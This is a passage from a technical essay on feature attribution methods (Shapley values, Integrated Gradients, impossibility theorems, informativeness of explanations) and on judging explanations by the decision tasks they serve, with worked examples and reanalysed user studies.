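The best reason to think that some attributions measure a real effect is that marginal Shapley values describe interventions on a model's input numbers. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this argument precise. If someone fixes the inputs in a set $S$ and leaves the rest alone, the rest keep their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is

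$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the inputs outside $S$. Marginal Shapley values use exactly this quantity, so they average the results of real experiments on the model.

Janzing and colleagues compare them with conditional Shapley values on a model with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The inputs are always equal, and both are 0 or both are 1 with equal probability. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the second input. The table gives the expected output for the case $(1, 1)$.

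| Inputs that count as present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. Someone who observes that $X_2$ is 1 knows that $X_1$ is 1 too, but setting $X_2$ to 1 does not change $X_1$. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be added gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ marginal scores of 0.5 and 0, and conditional scores of 0.25 each. Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional result a mistake because it gives half the credit to an input the model never uses.

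They also report experiments in which marginal Shapley values came closer to the correct attributions of linear models. These experiments add little to the argument because the correct attributions were defined by the same formula that marginal Shapley values follow for a linear model, and the dispute is over whether that formula is the right standard.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values did better in its loan test, but the paper also includes a test where the aim was to learn about biology. The researchers took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from each correlated group and leave out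 the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values also assign credit to genes that the lasso left out.

This is weaker support for conditional values than it seems, because the researchers got a similar improvement by keeping marginal values and switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. Spreading credit also cannot separate a gene that affects the response from one that merely correlates with it, though it helps when a laboratory wants candidates for further testing.

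Conditional values can also change when redundant features are added, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) illustrates. Suppose the two-input example gains a third input that always equals the other two. The model still uses only $x_1$, but the conditional score of $x_1$ falls from 1/4 to 1/6 because three inputs now share the credit. An auditor measuring how much a model relies on a protected attribute could therefore get different answers depending on how many proxies for that attribute the analysis lists as separate features.

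The main objection to marginal values is that computing them requires running the model on impossible inputs. In the example, they depend on the output at $(1, 0)$, which never occurs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with inputs $X_1$, $X_2$ and their product $X_3 = X_1 X_2$. Changing one input while holding the others fixed almost always makes this equation false, and the model was not trained on such cases. Its outputs there can be arbitrary, but they still affect the explanation.

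The effect can be arbitrarily large. The two inputs are always equal, so the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $6x_1 - 5x_2$ give identical predictions. Their marginal scores at $(1, 1)$ are $(0.5, 0)$, $(0, 0.5)$ and $(3, -2.5)$, but all three have conditional scores of $(0.25, 0.25)$. Someone could exploit this freedom to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminate on realistic cases but not on the artificial inputs that a common SHAP algorithm generates, so the explanations look fair.

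Neither side is right in general, because "what the model does" is ambiguous when some inputs never occur. A programmer who might feed the model a case like $(1, 0)$ should care how it responds, while an applicant whose two inputs always move together has less reason to. Most software uses marginal values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, use them by default.

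### How an average of interventions can mislead

Suppose, then, that the impossible inputs do not matter and each score is an average of legitimate interventions. It can still point the wrong way. Take a model with a single input, $f(x) = x^2 - x$, at $x = 1$, with a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1. Since the scores must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, the only score has to equal that gap:

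$$\phi = f(1) - E[f(X)] = 0 - \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The score is negative because the output of 0 is below the average of one third. But the slope of the model at that point is $2x - 1 = +1$, so someone who took the negative score to mean that raising the input would lower the output would be wrong.

Changing the baseline changes the score but not the slope. The score is $+1/6$ if the baseline is spread between 0 and 1, 0 if it is fixed at 0, and −2 if it is fixed at −1. In each case, the score correctly measures the effect of replacing the input with a value from the baseline, which may be far from 1, rather than the effect of changing the input slightly.

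Examples like this are not rare among the models $ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline again spread between −1 and 1. The score and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which happens 24% of the time. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this probability is between 25% and 50% for a related set of cases, in which the baseline puts more weight far from zero.

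### The impossibility theorem

Their main theorem is much more general. It applies to every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, then the score of input $j$ is the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

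The theorem covers marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which have both properties, but not gradients or LIME, which lack at least one. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, but it would need a different proof.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The person reading it has two hypotheses about how the model behaves when one input moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. For recourse, the hypotheses might be that the output rises with the input or that it falls. For a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, they might be that the output stays the same when the feature changes or that it moves by at least some minimum amount. The person sees only the scores and applies a rule $h$, which gives the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis.

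Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. The theorem is that for every rule,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each, and so does always choosing the same hypothesis, with 1 for one and 0 for the other.

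The proof works by constructing two models that behave differently near the person's input but get the same score. Suppose there is one input, its present value is 3, and the baseline is spread evenly between 0 and 4. The first model is the straight line $x - 3$. Its output at 3 is 0 and its average is −1, so the score is $0 - (-1) = 1$. The second model is shaped like a tent:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 3x - 5 & \text{for } x \leq 2 \\ 3 - x & \text{for } x > 2. \end{cases}$$

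The second model also outputs 0 at 3. It averages −2 over the lower half of the range and 0 over the upper half, so its overall average is −1 and its score is also 1. Yet between 2 and 4 the first model rises and the second falls.

Both models get a score of 1, so any rule the person uses must give the same answers with the same probabilities for both. If the person answers "falling" with probability $p$, they are right about the line with probability $1 - p$ and the tent with probability $p$. These add up to 1, which gives the theorem's bound. The general proof uses the same construction for any pair of local behaviours and any score. It keeps the model fixed near $x$ and adjusts it further away until the average over the baseline has the value completeness requires. With many inputs, linearity allows the same construction for one input at a time.

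The construction depends on two assumptions. One is that the input can vary continuously around its present value and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the person is asking about. Otherwise there would be nowhere to tilt the model. Bilodeau and colleagues say the result extends to discrete inputs that take more than a few values.

The other assumption is that the set of possible models includes functions like the tent. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, can represent any such function if they are large enough. Linear models cannot, and for them an attribution does reveal the behaviour. If we knew that the model above was a straight line, we could divide the score of 1 by the distance of 1 between the input and the baseline's average to get its slope, which is 1.

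The theorem shows what people cannot learn from SHAP and Integrated Gradients because these methods satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a different kind of result, one showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues show why this matters with a study of cancer trials. The study's researchers wanted to know which eligibility criteria a trial could drop, and they took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a criterion is either applied or dropped, but the inference is still unsafe. Suppose that applying either of two criteria alone raises the ratio by 0.1, but applying both gives the same ratio as applying neither. Each criterion then has a Shapley value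 of $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.1) = 0$, although dropping either one from a trial that uses both would raise the ratio by 0.1.

### Experiments on trained networks

The worst case includes models that training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions do better on ordinary networks, using five standard tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three standard collections of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network.

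To find the true answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its spread in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. For recourse, they checked whether the output was higher on average above the feature's present value than below it. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. They then measured how well the attribution scores predicted these answers at 40 cut-offs.

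SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some tables, simpler methods did much better: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly perturbed copies of the input. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simple enough that the slope at a point still indicates how the output changes some distance away. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

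These results are less damning than the theorem, which covers every possible way of reading a score, because the experiments only compared the score or its absolute size with a cut-off. That method fails even for a linear model, where a positive weight gives a negative score to any input below the baseline, and an input at the baseline scores zero however large its weight. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of zero, which was the average in the tabular data. This would be expected if the sign was part of the problem, since no input can be below its minimum. Dividing each score by the input's distance from the baseline might have helped SHAP too, although Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction only partly worked on their simulated loans.

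The other reason applies to the image experiments, which treated each pixel as a feature. People look at the overall pattern of a heat map, and the map could still highlight the right region even though performance on single pixels was near random. The experiments do show that the common practice of reading a score's sign as a direction and its size as sensitivity is unreliable on ordinary trained networks.

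### Asking the model directly

Someone with access to the model can avoid the problem by running it on the changed inputs in question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for spurious features. Suppose that the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, and that somewhere within a distance $\delta$ the feature moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Then $n$ evaluations at random points detect this with probability

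$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and they never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, a 5% range for the feature and a 1% change in the output, the fraction is 0.4, and five evaluations give a detection rate of 92%.

The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same figures, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Testing the ten pixels separately would take about 50, but would miss any effect that appears only when several pixels change at once. In the experiments, SHAP combined 100 baseline cases with 500 subsets of features to explain each table row, which can also take tens of thousands of evaluations.

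Direct querying has limits too. The guarantee requires knowing $L$, a bound on how fast the output can change, which few people know for a large network. Querying also requires access to the model, which a refused applicant usually lacks. The applicant would have to rely on the lender to run the right queries and report the results, for instance that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's credit card balance had been 2,000 dollars lower.

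### When an explanation carries information

Bilodeau and colleagues start from a particular question about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an explanation helps with any question about the model's other predictions. Its definition, in a version dated 30 November 2026, compares two sets of models.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that the recipient considers possible, given what they already know. Learning the prediction at their own input $x_0$ rules out every model that disagrees with it, which leaves a set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Learning the explanation then rules out every model that would have received a different explanation, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Suppose we draw more inputs at random and list every combination of outputs that each set allows on them. The explanation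 is informative if, with positive probability, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ allows fewer combinations than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. If the two lists are always the same, the recipient learns nothing from the explanation about how the model treats anyone else, or how it would treat the recipient if their own details were different.

An attribution that rules out some models may still not narrow down the possible outputs on the sample. A decision tree's output is constant within each region and jumps at the borders, so its gradient is zero except at the borders, where it is undefined. A zero gradient at $x_0$ therefore rules out trees with a border exactly through $x_0$. But moving that border very slightly gives another tree with a zero gradient at $x_0$ and the same outputs on the sample.

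The table summarises which explanations are informative and when. An anchor is a rule such as "income below 40,000 and more than two late payments". It is reported with its precision, which is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same decision as the case being explained.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | A function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
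| Marginal SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | | A decision tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Some input that gets a different decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| The closest input that gets a different decision | | A tree or continuous function, even without such limits |

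The SHAP result holds because the scores at $x_0$ depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, randomly drawn people almost never share an exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore treat those people in any way and use tiny separate branches to produce the applicant's scores.

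A limit on depth removes this freedom. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ end points, so it can output at most $2^K$ different values. Once matching the predictions on a large enough sample takes up all of these values, none are left for adjusting the scores. The recipient of the explanation can then rule out some combinations of predictions. By the same reasoning, if the gradient can change only gradually, its value at $x_0$ constrains the outputs nearby.

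This also clears up an apparent conflict over gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient correctly indicates whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues find gradients uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Both results can hold because how small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient. For example, adding microscopic ripples to a straight line can give it any slope at a given point.

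Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations or ordinary counterfactuals is still uninformative for the same unrestricted sets of models. They propose reporting something about the model's complexity along with the explanation, such as the maximum depth of its trees. This narrows the set of possible models the recipient has to consider, without changing the scores.

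### What the worst case leaves open

Both sets of theorems concern conclusions that are certain or guaranteed for every possible model. But training tends to produce some functions more often than others, and a tent whose slope changes exactly where it would mislead one applicant may be very unlikely. If 99% of trained models with a given score rise with the input, the score is good evidence that the model being explained does too. The score would still be uninformative under the definition of Günther and colleagues, who leave a high-probability version for future work. They also limit their results to tabular data and say that explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code.

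Marginal values worked in the loan test in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, where the possible models were simple. The model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds are a linear function of the inputs. Given the theorems, anyone who claims that a score reveals how a large neural network would respond to a change needs evidence about that kind of model, for example from tests in which researchers plant a known defect and check whether the explanation reveals it.

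The theorems also concern the model's behaviour on other inputs, but people ask about individual predictions too. Günther and colleagues consider models that add up a separate function of each feature. In these models, the SHAP value is exactly what the feature contributed to a given prediction, relative to its average contribution. If those functions can be arbitrarily complicated, the value is still uninformative about other inputs, because the contribution of an income of 50,000 implies nothing about the contribution of 51,000. The explanation could satisfy an applicant who wants to know whether a mistaken entry counted against them, but it would be no use to one who plans to earn more.

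### Correlated features and recourse

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when two features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and also put every pair of features in order. Suppose the two features are income and the ratio of debt to income. Training the same kind of model twice can produce two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on the ratio. A ranking that always puts the same one of these features first is wrong about one of the models. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

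They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order keeps changing. That suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter for predicting the outcome. It suits a refused loan applicant less well, because one model made the decision, and if that model relied on income, the explanation should show that. An explanation that changes when the model changes may be accurate, so the instability isn't evidence that a ranking misdescribes the model, though it is a good reason not to treat the ranking as a fact about borrowers.

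For a single model, an attribution's usefulness for recourse can conflict with its stability. Bilodeau and colleagues summarise an earlier proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attributions which change continuously with the input must sometimes fail to provide recourse. Suppose a model approves anyone whose input is at most −1 or at least 1. The shorter way to approval is down for an applicant at −0.1 and up for an applicant at 0.1. A score that points the right way for both and changes continuously must be zero somewhere between them. An applicant at that point is refused but gets a score that recommends no change. A method can avoid this by jumping from one direction to the other, but then two almost identical applicants get opposite advice.

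### Necessity and sufficiency

Many people who ask for an explanation want to know which inputs were sufficient or necessary for a decision, which a score cannot express. A set of inputs is sufficient for a decision if keeping them as they are guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are. An input is necessary if changing it alone would change the decision. Suppose one lender refuses applicants who have both late payments and high credit use, and another refuses applicants who have either. Both lenders refuse an applicant with both problems. If the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, the Shapley values are one half for each problem at both lenders. But the applicant can get a loan from the first lender by fixing either problem, because each is necessary for the refusal, and has to fix both to get one from the second, because each is sufficient for the refusal.

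A score can also be zero for the only input that matters. Take a model with two inputs that are independent fair coins, and these outputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |

At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1, and $x_1 = 1$ is sufficient for it, since changing $x_2$ makes no difference. Changing $x_1$ would raise the output to 2. The average output is 0.5 when neither input is known, 1 when only $x_1$ is known, and 1.5 when only $x_2$ is known. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.5) = 0$, and that of $x_2$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.5$. So $x_2$ gets all the credit, even though changing it has no effect when $x_1 = 1$. The inputs are independent, so marginal and conditional Shapley values agree, and all four input combinations are possible.

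*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that such cases exist even when the Shapley values are exact. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed, and it finds relevant features with scores of zero alongside irrelevant ones with nonzero scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. The Shapley value is still correct as an average. In the table, learning that $x_2$ is 1 raises the expected output for someone who does not yet know $x_1$. But the papers are right that the scores would mislead someone looking for the grounds of this particular decision.

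Statements about sufficiency and necessity also do better on the test of Günther and colleagues. An anchor with a precision of 1 is a sufficient condition, and it is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because everyone who fits the rule gets the same decision. The closest input with a different decision is also informative, because no smaller change would have altered the outcome. Both are hard to obtain for a complicated model. Günther and colleagues point out that practical software finds counterfactuals by heuristic search, which cannot guarantee that no closer one exists. Without that guarantee, a counterfactual reveals the decision at only one more point.

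## The case for judging an explanation by the task it serves

A score that would mislead a loan applicant can be what an engineer needs, so it makes little sense to call an explanation method good or bad in general. One proposal is to choose a task first, then test whether people do it better with the explanation than without it. The argument for this has become more specific over the past ten years, and a recent version includes a way to estimate how much an explanation could help before running an experiment.

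### From a complaint to a workflow

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word. He asked why anyone wants an interpretation, since a model's accuracy can be measured without one. He answered that accuracy on test data doesn't capture everything that matters when a model is used. For example, one model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to prioritize patients would have given them less of the treatment that kept them alive.

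Lipton also noticed that vague goals can make explanations pointless. If "trust" means confidence that a model will predict well, a good record of accuracy is enough to establish it. He therefore wanted papers that explain finished models to state a clear objective and show evidence of meeting it, but he did not specify what kind of evidence.

Doshi-Velez and Kim filled that gap with three levels of evaluation. They also proposed that people need explanations when nobody can fully write down what the system should do. An engineer cannot list every way a self-driving car might fail, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to program. They expected tasks to need similar explanations if they left similar things unspecified and had similar time pressure and users. For instance, a doctor at a bedside and a moderator removing abusive posts both judge one case quickly, while a scientist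 exploring genetic data may have days.

Valerie Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned these ideas into a three-step procedure. They compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray shows a broken bone and a heart-rate monitor shows an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a general understanding of the patient's health. They illustrate the procedure with an imaginary team debugging a model that detects objects in photographs.

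1. Define a use case. "Debugging" is too broad to test. The team suspects that the model detects tennis rackets by looking for the people who hold them, so it settles on finding out whether a model relies on one object that often appears with another.
2. Choose methods, after checking that simpler tools are not enough. When people make decisions with a model's help, for instance, showing them its confidence can work about as well as an explanation. The team must also decide how to read each explanation. Chen and her co-authors criticise the habit of treating SHAP values as the slopes of a local linear model, which is the reading that the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues rules out.
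3. Compare the methods. The team first checks that each one is faithful. It then trains some models on photographs with an artificial correlation and others on photographs without it, and measures whether the explanations give more weight to the person when the model has the fault. Finally, it counts how often data scientists can pick out the faulty models with each explanation.

This approach goes beyond Doshi-Velez and Kim in two ways. The team compares the explanation with tools that are not explanations, and checks whether its faithfulness score correlates with success on the task. If it does, later teams can use the score to rule out bad methods with less effort.

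### States, actions, utility and signals

Suppose that data scientists find 60% of the faulty models with an explanation and 55% without it. The gain might be small because the explanation is poor, because people were already doing nearly as well as the evidence allows, or because they failed to use the information the explanation offered. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to separate these possibilities. Its main example is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy.

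- The state, $s$, is the unknown fact that determines which choice is right. Here it is whether the patient has the disease.
- The action, $a$, is the choice to perform a biopsy or not.
- The utility, $u(a, s)$, is how good each action is in each state. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. No biopsy scores $\epsilon$ in either case, and Guo and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.5$ for illustration.
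- The signals are what the doctor can see: information about the patient such as a chest X-ray, $x$, the model's prediction, $\hat{y}$, and the explanation, $z$.

They then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each combination of signals and states occurs and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. The average score of this reasoner after seeing a signal $V$ is

$$R_V = E_v\Big[\max_a E\big[u(a, s) \mid V = v\big]\Big].$$

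Without any signal, the reasoner has to take the same action for everyone, and its score is $R_\varnothing = \max_a E[u(a, s)]$.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of X-ray, and that 74% of patients with the first kind have the disease but only 20% of patients with the second. Overall, 47% have it. Performing a biopsy on everyone scores 0.47 and performing none scores 0.5, so $R_\varnothing = 0.5$. A reasoner who sees the X-rays performs biopsies only on patients with the first kind and scores

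$$R_X = 0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.62.$$

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that adding the explanation never raises the ideal score:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}.$$

The software computes $z$ from $x$ and $\hat{y}$, so anyone with both and unlimited computing power could already work out $z$. Seeing $z$ therefore changes neither the probability of the disease nor the best action. Similarly, telling someone the sum of two numbers they already have gives them no new information, although it would help most people if the numbers were long. If the doctor has all the model's inputs, even the model's prediction adds no information.

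Anyone who offers an explanation to help with such a decision therefore assumes that its readers fall short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Some people perceive the information in the X-ray only imprecisely, and they may find an explanation easier than the image to connect with the disease. Others judge the probabilities correctly but choose erratically, and an explanation may help them estimate whether the model is right and decide when to follow it. Someone who knows nothing about how the features, the prediction and the disease relate cannot benefit in either way. To help that person, the explanation would have to state something directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

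The proof applies only when the explanation is the same function of $x$ and $\hat{y}$ in every state. This is true when the state is a fact about the patient, but not when it is a fact about the model, such as whether it relies on a watermark. Two models can give the same prediction for one X-ray and still have different SHAP values, since SHAP also depends on what each model does with other inputs. Even an ideal reasoner could then learn something from the explanation that it could not learn from the input and prediction alone. So the result applies more clearly to doctors who use a model's advice than to engineers who look for the model's faults.

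### Three kinds of value

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which the table applies to the invented X-rays. The doctor is assumed to correctly identify a patient's kind of X-ray 70% of the time without an explanation and 90% of the time with one, and to biopsy the patients judged to have the first kind.

| Value | Formula | What it measures | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | $R_X - R_\varnothing$ | How much the best possible use of the patient's information could add | 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 |
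| Human-complementary | $R_X - R_{A^H}$ | How much of that information the doctor's decisions without the explanation leave unused | 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08 |
| Behavioural | $B - B_{\neg \mathcal{E}}$ | How much the explanation raises real people's average score | 0.59 − 0.54 = 0.05 |

In this example, the explanation provides about two thirds of the available improvement. The term $R_{A^H}$ is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the doctor's decisions. It can be higher than the doctor's own score. For instance, if a doctor performed biopsies on exactly the wrong patients, the ideal reasoner would reverse every decision.

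The first two values do not depend on the explanation, which Guo and colleagues consider an advantage. Researchers can discover that a task leaves no room for improvement before they design anything for it. They can also compare methods by calculating how much an ideal reasoner would gain from the explanation alone, $R_Z - R_\varnothing$.

Guo and colleagues built a real version of the biopsy example from hospital records and chest X-rays, using blood tests to define who had heart disease. The theoretical value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the score without any signal. They compared LIME, SHAP, the most similar patient with the same predicted label, and the most similar patient with a different one. The similar patients carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP, but each explanation on its own fell far short of 0.12.

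The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the baseline decisions captured almost none of the available information. This is weak evidence about doctors, because Guo and colleagues produced the decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' reports. No doctor took part, so the example has no behavioural value.

The ceiling $R_X$ is hard to estimate for images or text. Every X-ray is unique, so a naive calculation would match each one to its known outcome and yield perfect decisions. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking that decisions based on the groups work almost as well on new data. They note that the result is a true upper limit only if the people in the experiment also see the grouped information. In the two earlier experiments they reanalysed, participants read the full reviews, so those ceilings are estimates that a good reader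 might exceed.

Scoring explanations with a utility function also conflicts somewhat with Doshi-Velez and Kim's reason for wanting explanations. They thought people need them when nobody can write down the full objective, and a utility function is a written objective. Guo and colleagues allow for some uncertainty about the utility function, since a researcher who does not know how much worse a missed disease is than a needless biopsy can calculate an explanation's value over a range of trade-offs and report the worst case. But their method still requires a definite state to score each decision against, and a hospital ethicist who is unsure what would count as unfair treatment does not have one.

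### A random heatmap that helped

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the fake ones. People do about as well as chance at this task, while a linear model based on which words appear in a review classified 87% of new reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and received a small bonus for each correct answer.

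Some participants saw the model's answer with a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the model. Others saw its answer with two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. Another group got a heatmap that shaded ten randomly chosen words. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the results to calculate how much each explanation added to accuracy.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
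|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Random shading produced about 70% of the gain from real shading. The margin of error on the difference, roughly calculated from the intervals, is about as large as the difference itself, so the choice of which words to shade may have added nothing.

The likely explanation is that any heatmap makes people more willing to accept the model's answer. Suppose a participant adopts the model's answer for a share $t$ of the reviews and guesses the rest. The participant's expected accuracy is then

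$$0.87t + 0.5(1 - t) = 0.5 + 0.37t.$$

On this assumption, a gain of 0.07 requires people to adopt the model's answer on another 19% of reviews, and a gain of 0.10 requires another 27%. People could make either gain without understanding why a review is fake. If the model were right only 40% of the time, the same change in behaviour would make people less accurate.

Lai and Tan's other results fit this account. Telling participants that the model was highly accurate had about the same effect as adding an explanation to its answer. Participants followed the model more after reading any statement about its accuracy, even one that implied low accuracy. They still used some judgment, since they accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Heatmaps and similar reviews also helped slightly when the model's answer was hidden, which willingness to follow the answer cannot explain.

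Without the random heatmap, the 0.10 would have looked like good evidence that the model's word weights help people detect fake reviews. An experiment on an explanation therefore needs a placebo that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. It also needs enough cases where the model is wrong, because in those cases following the model more and understanding it better lead to different results. If a single sentence about accuracy helps as much as the heatmap, the sentence is the better choice for this task, as the second step of the workflow by Valerie Chen and her co-authors would have shown.

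The content of an explanation can matter on other tasks. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study by the same team, in which people who received actionable explanations of chess puzzles did significantly better on tests than people who received placebos. The placebo problem has also appeared with language models in place of human readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without a written account of the SHAP values. The accounts did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they tended to raise the judges' stated confidence. A placebo control indicated that this was due to the presence of text rather than its content.

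### Product reviews and a model audit

In the other experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people decided with a model's help whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The experiment tested four kinds of explanation, including some written by experts. The changes in accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.01 for books and from −0.02 to 0.00 for beers. The explanations contained information about the right answer, but almost all of it was already in the decisions people made without them. Guo and colleagues say their calculations would have predicted the failure if someone had done them before the experiment.

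The random heatmap makes it less clear what they would have based a prediction on. Ten random words give a reader of the full review no new information, yet they raised accuracy by 0.07. The two tasks may differ more in how much room people had to improve than in how much information any explanation gave them. People given only the model's answer captured about a fifth of the available value when judging fake reviews, whereas most readers can tell whether a reviewer liked a book. Two experiments analysed after the fact are not enough to establish that this explains the difference.

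Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to an audit of language models. They trained one small model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to decide which model had continued a prompt, given the prompt, the continuation and an explanation. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that ideally can be named. Each explanation listed one to five of these features with short descriptions.

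For an ideal reasoner, the explanation's value stopped growing at three features, which alone provided almost all the available information. The auditor's accuracy gains were 0.00 with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor used only part of the information in the features, and that training might help.

That auditor was Qwen3-14B, a language model that had also written the feature descriptions, and no people took part. Of the two conditions, only the one with SAE features told Qwen to act as a security analyst. This probably made little difference, because the analyst prompt with a single feature gave no gain. But the result is about how one language model reads descriptions of another's features, and a human auditor might do better or worse.

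### Should researchers define correctness first?

Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers should define what a correct explanation is before testing whether it helps. They complain that researchers design algorithms first and find uses for them later. The LIME paper, for example, never defines which features LIME should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important by definition.

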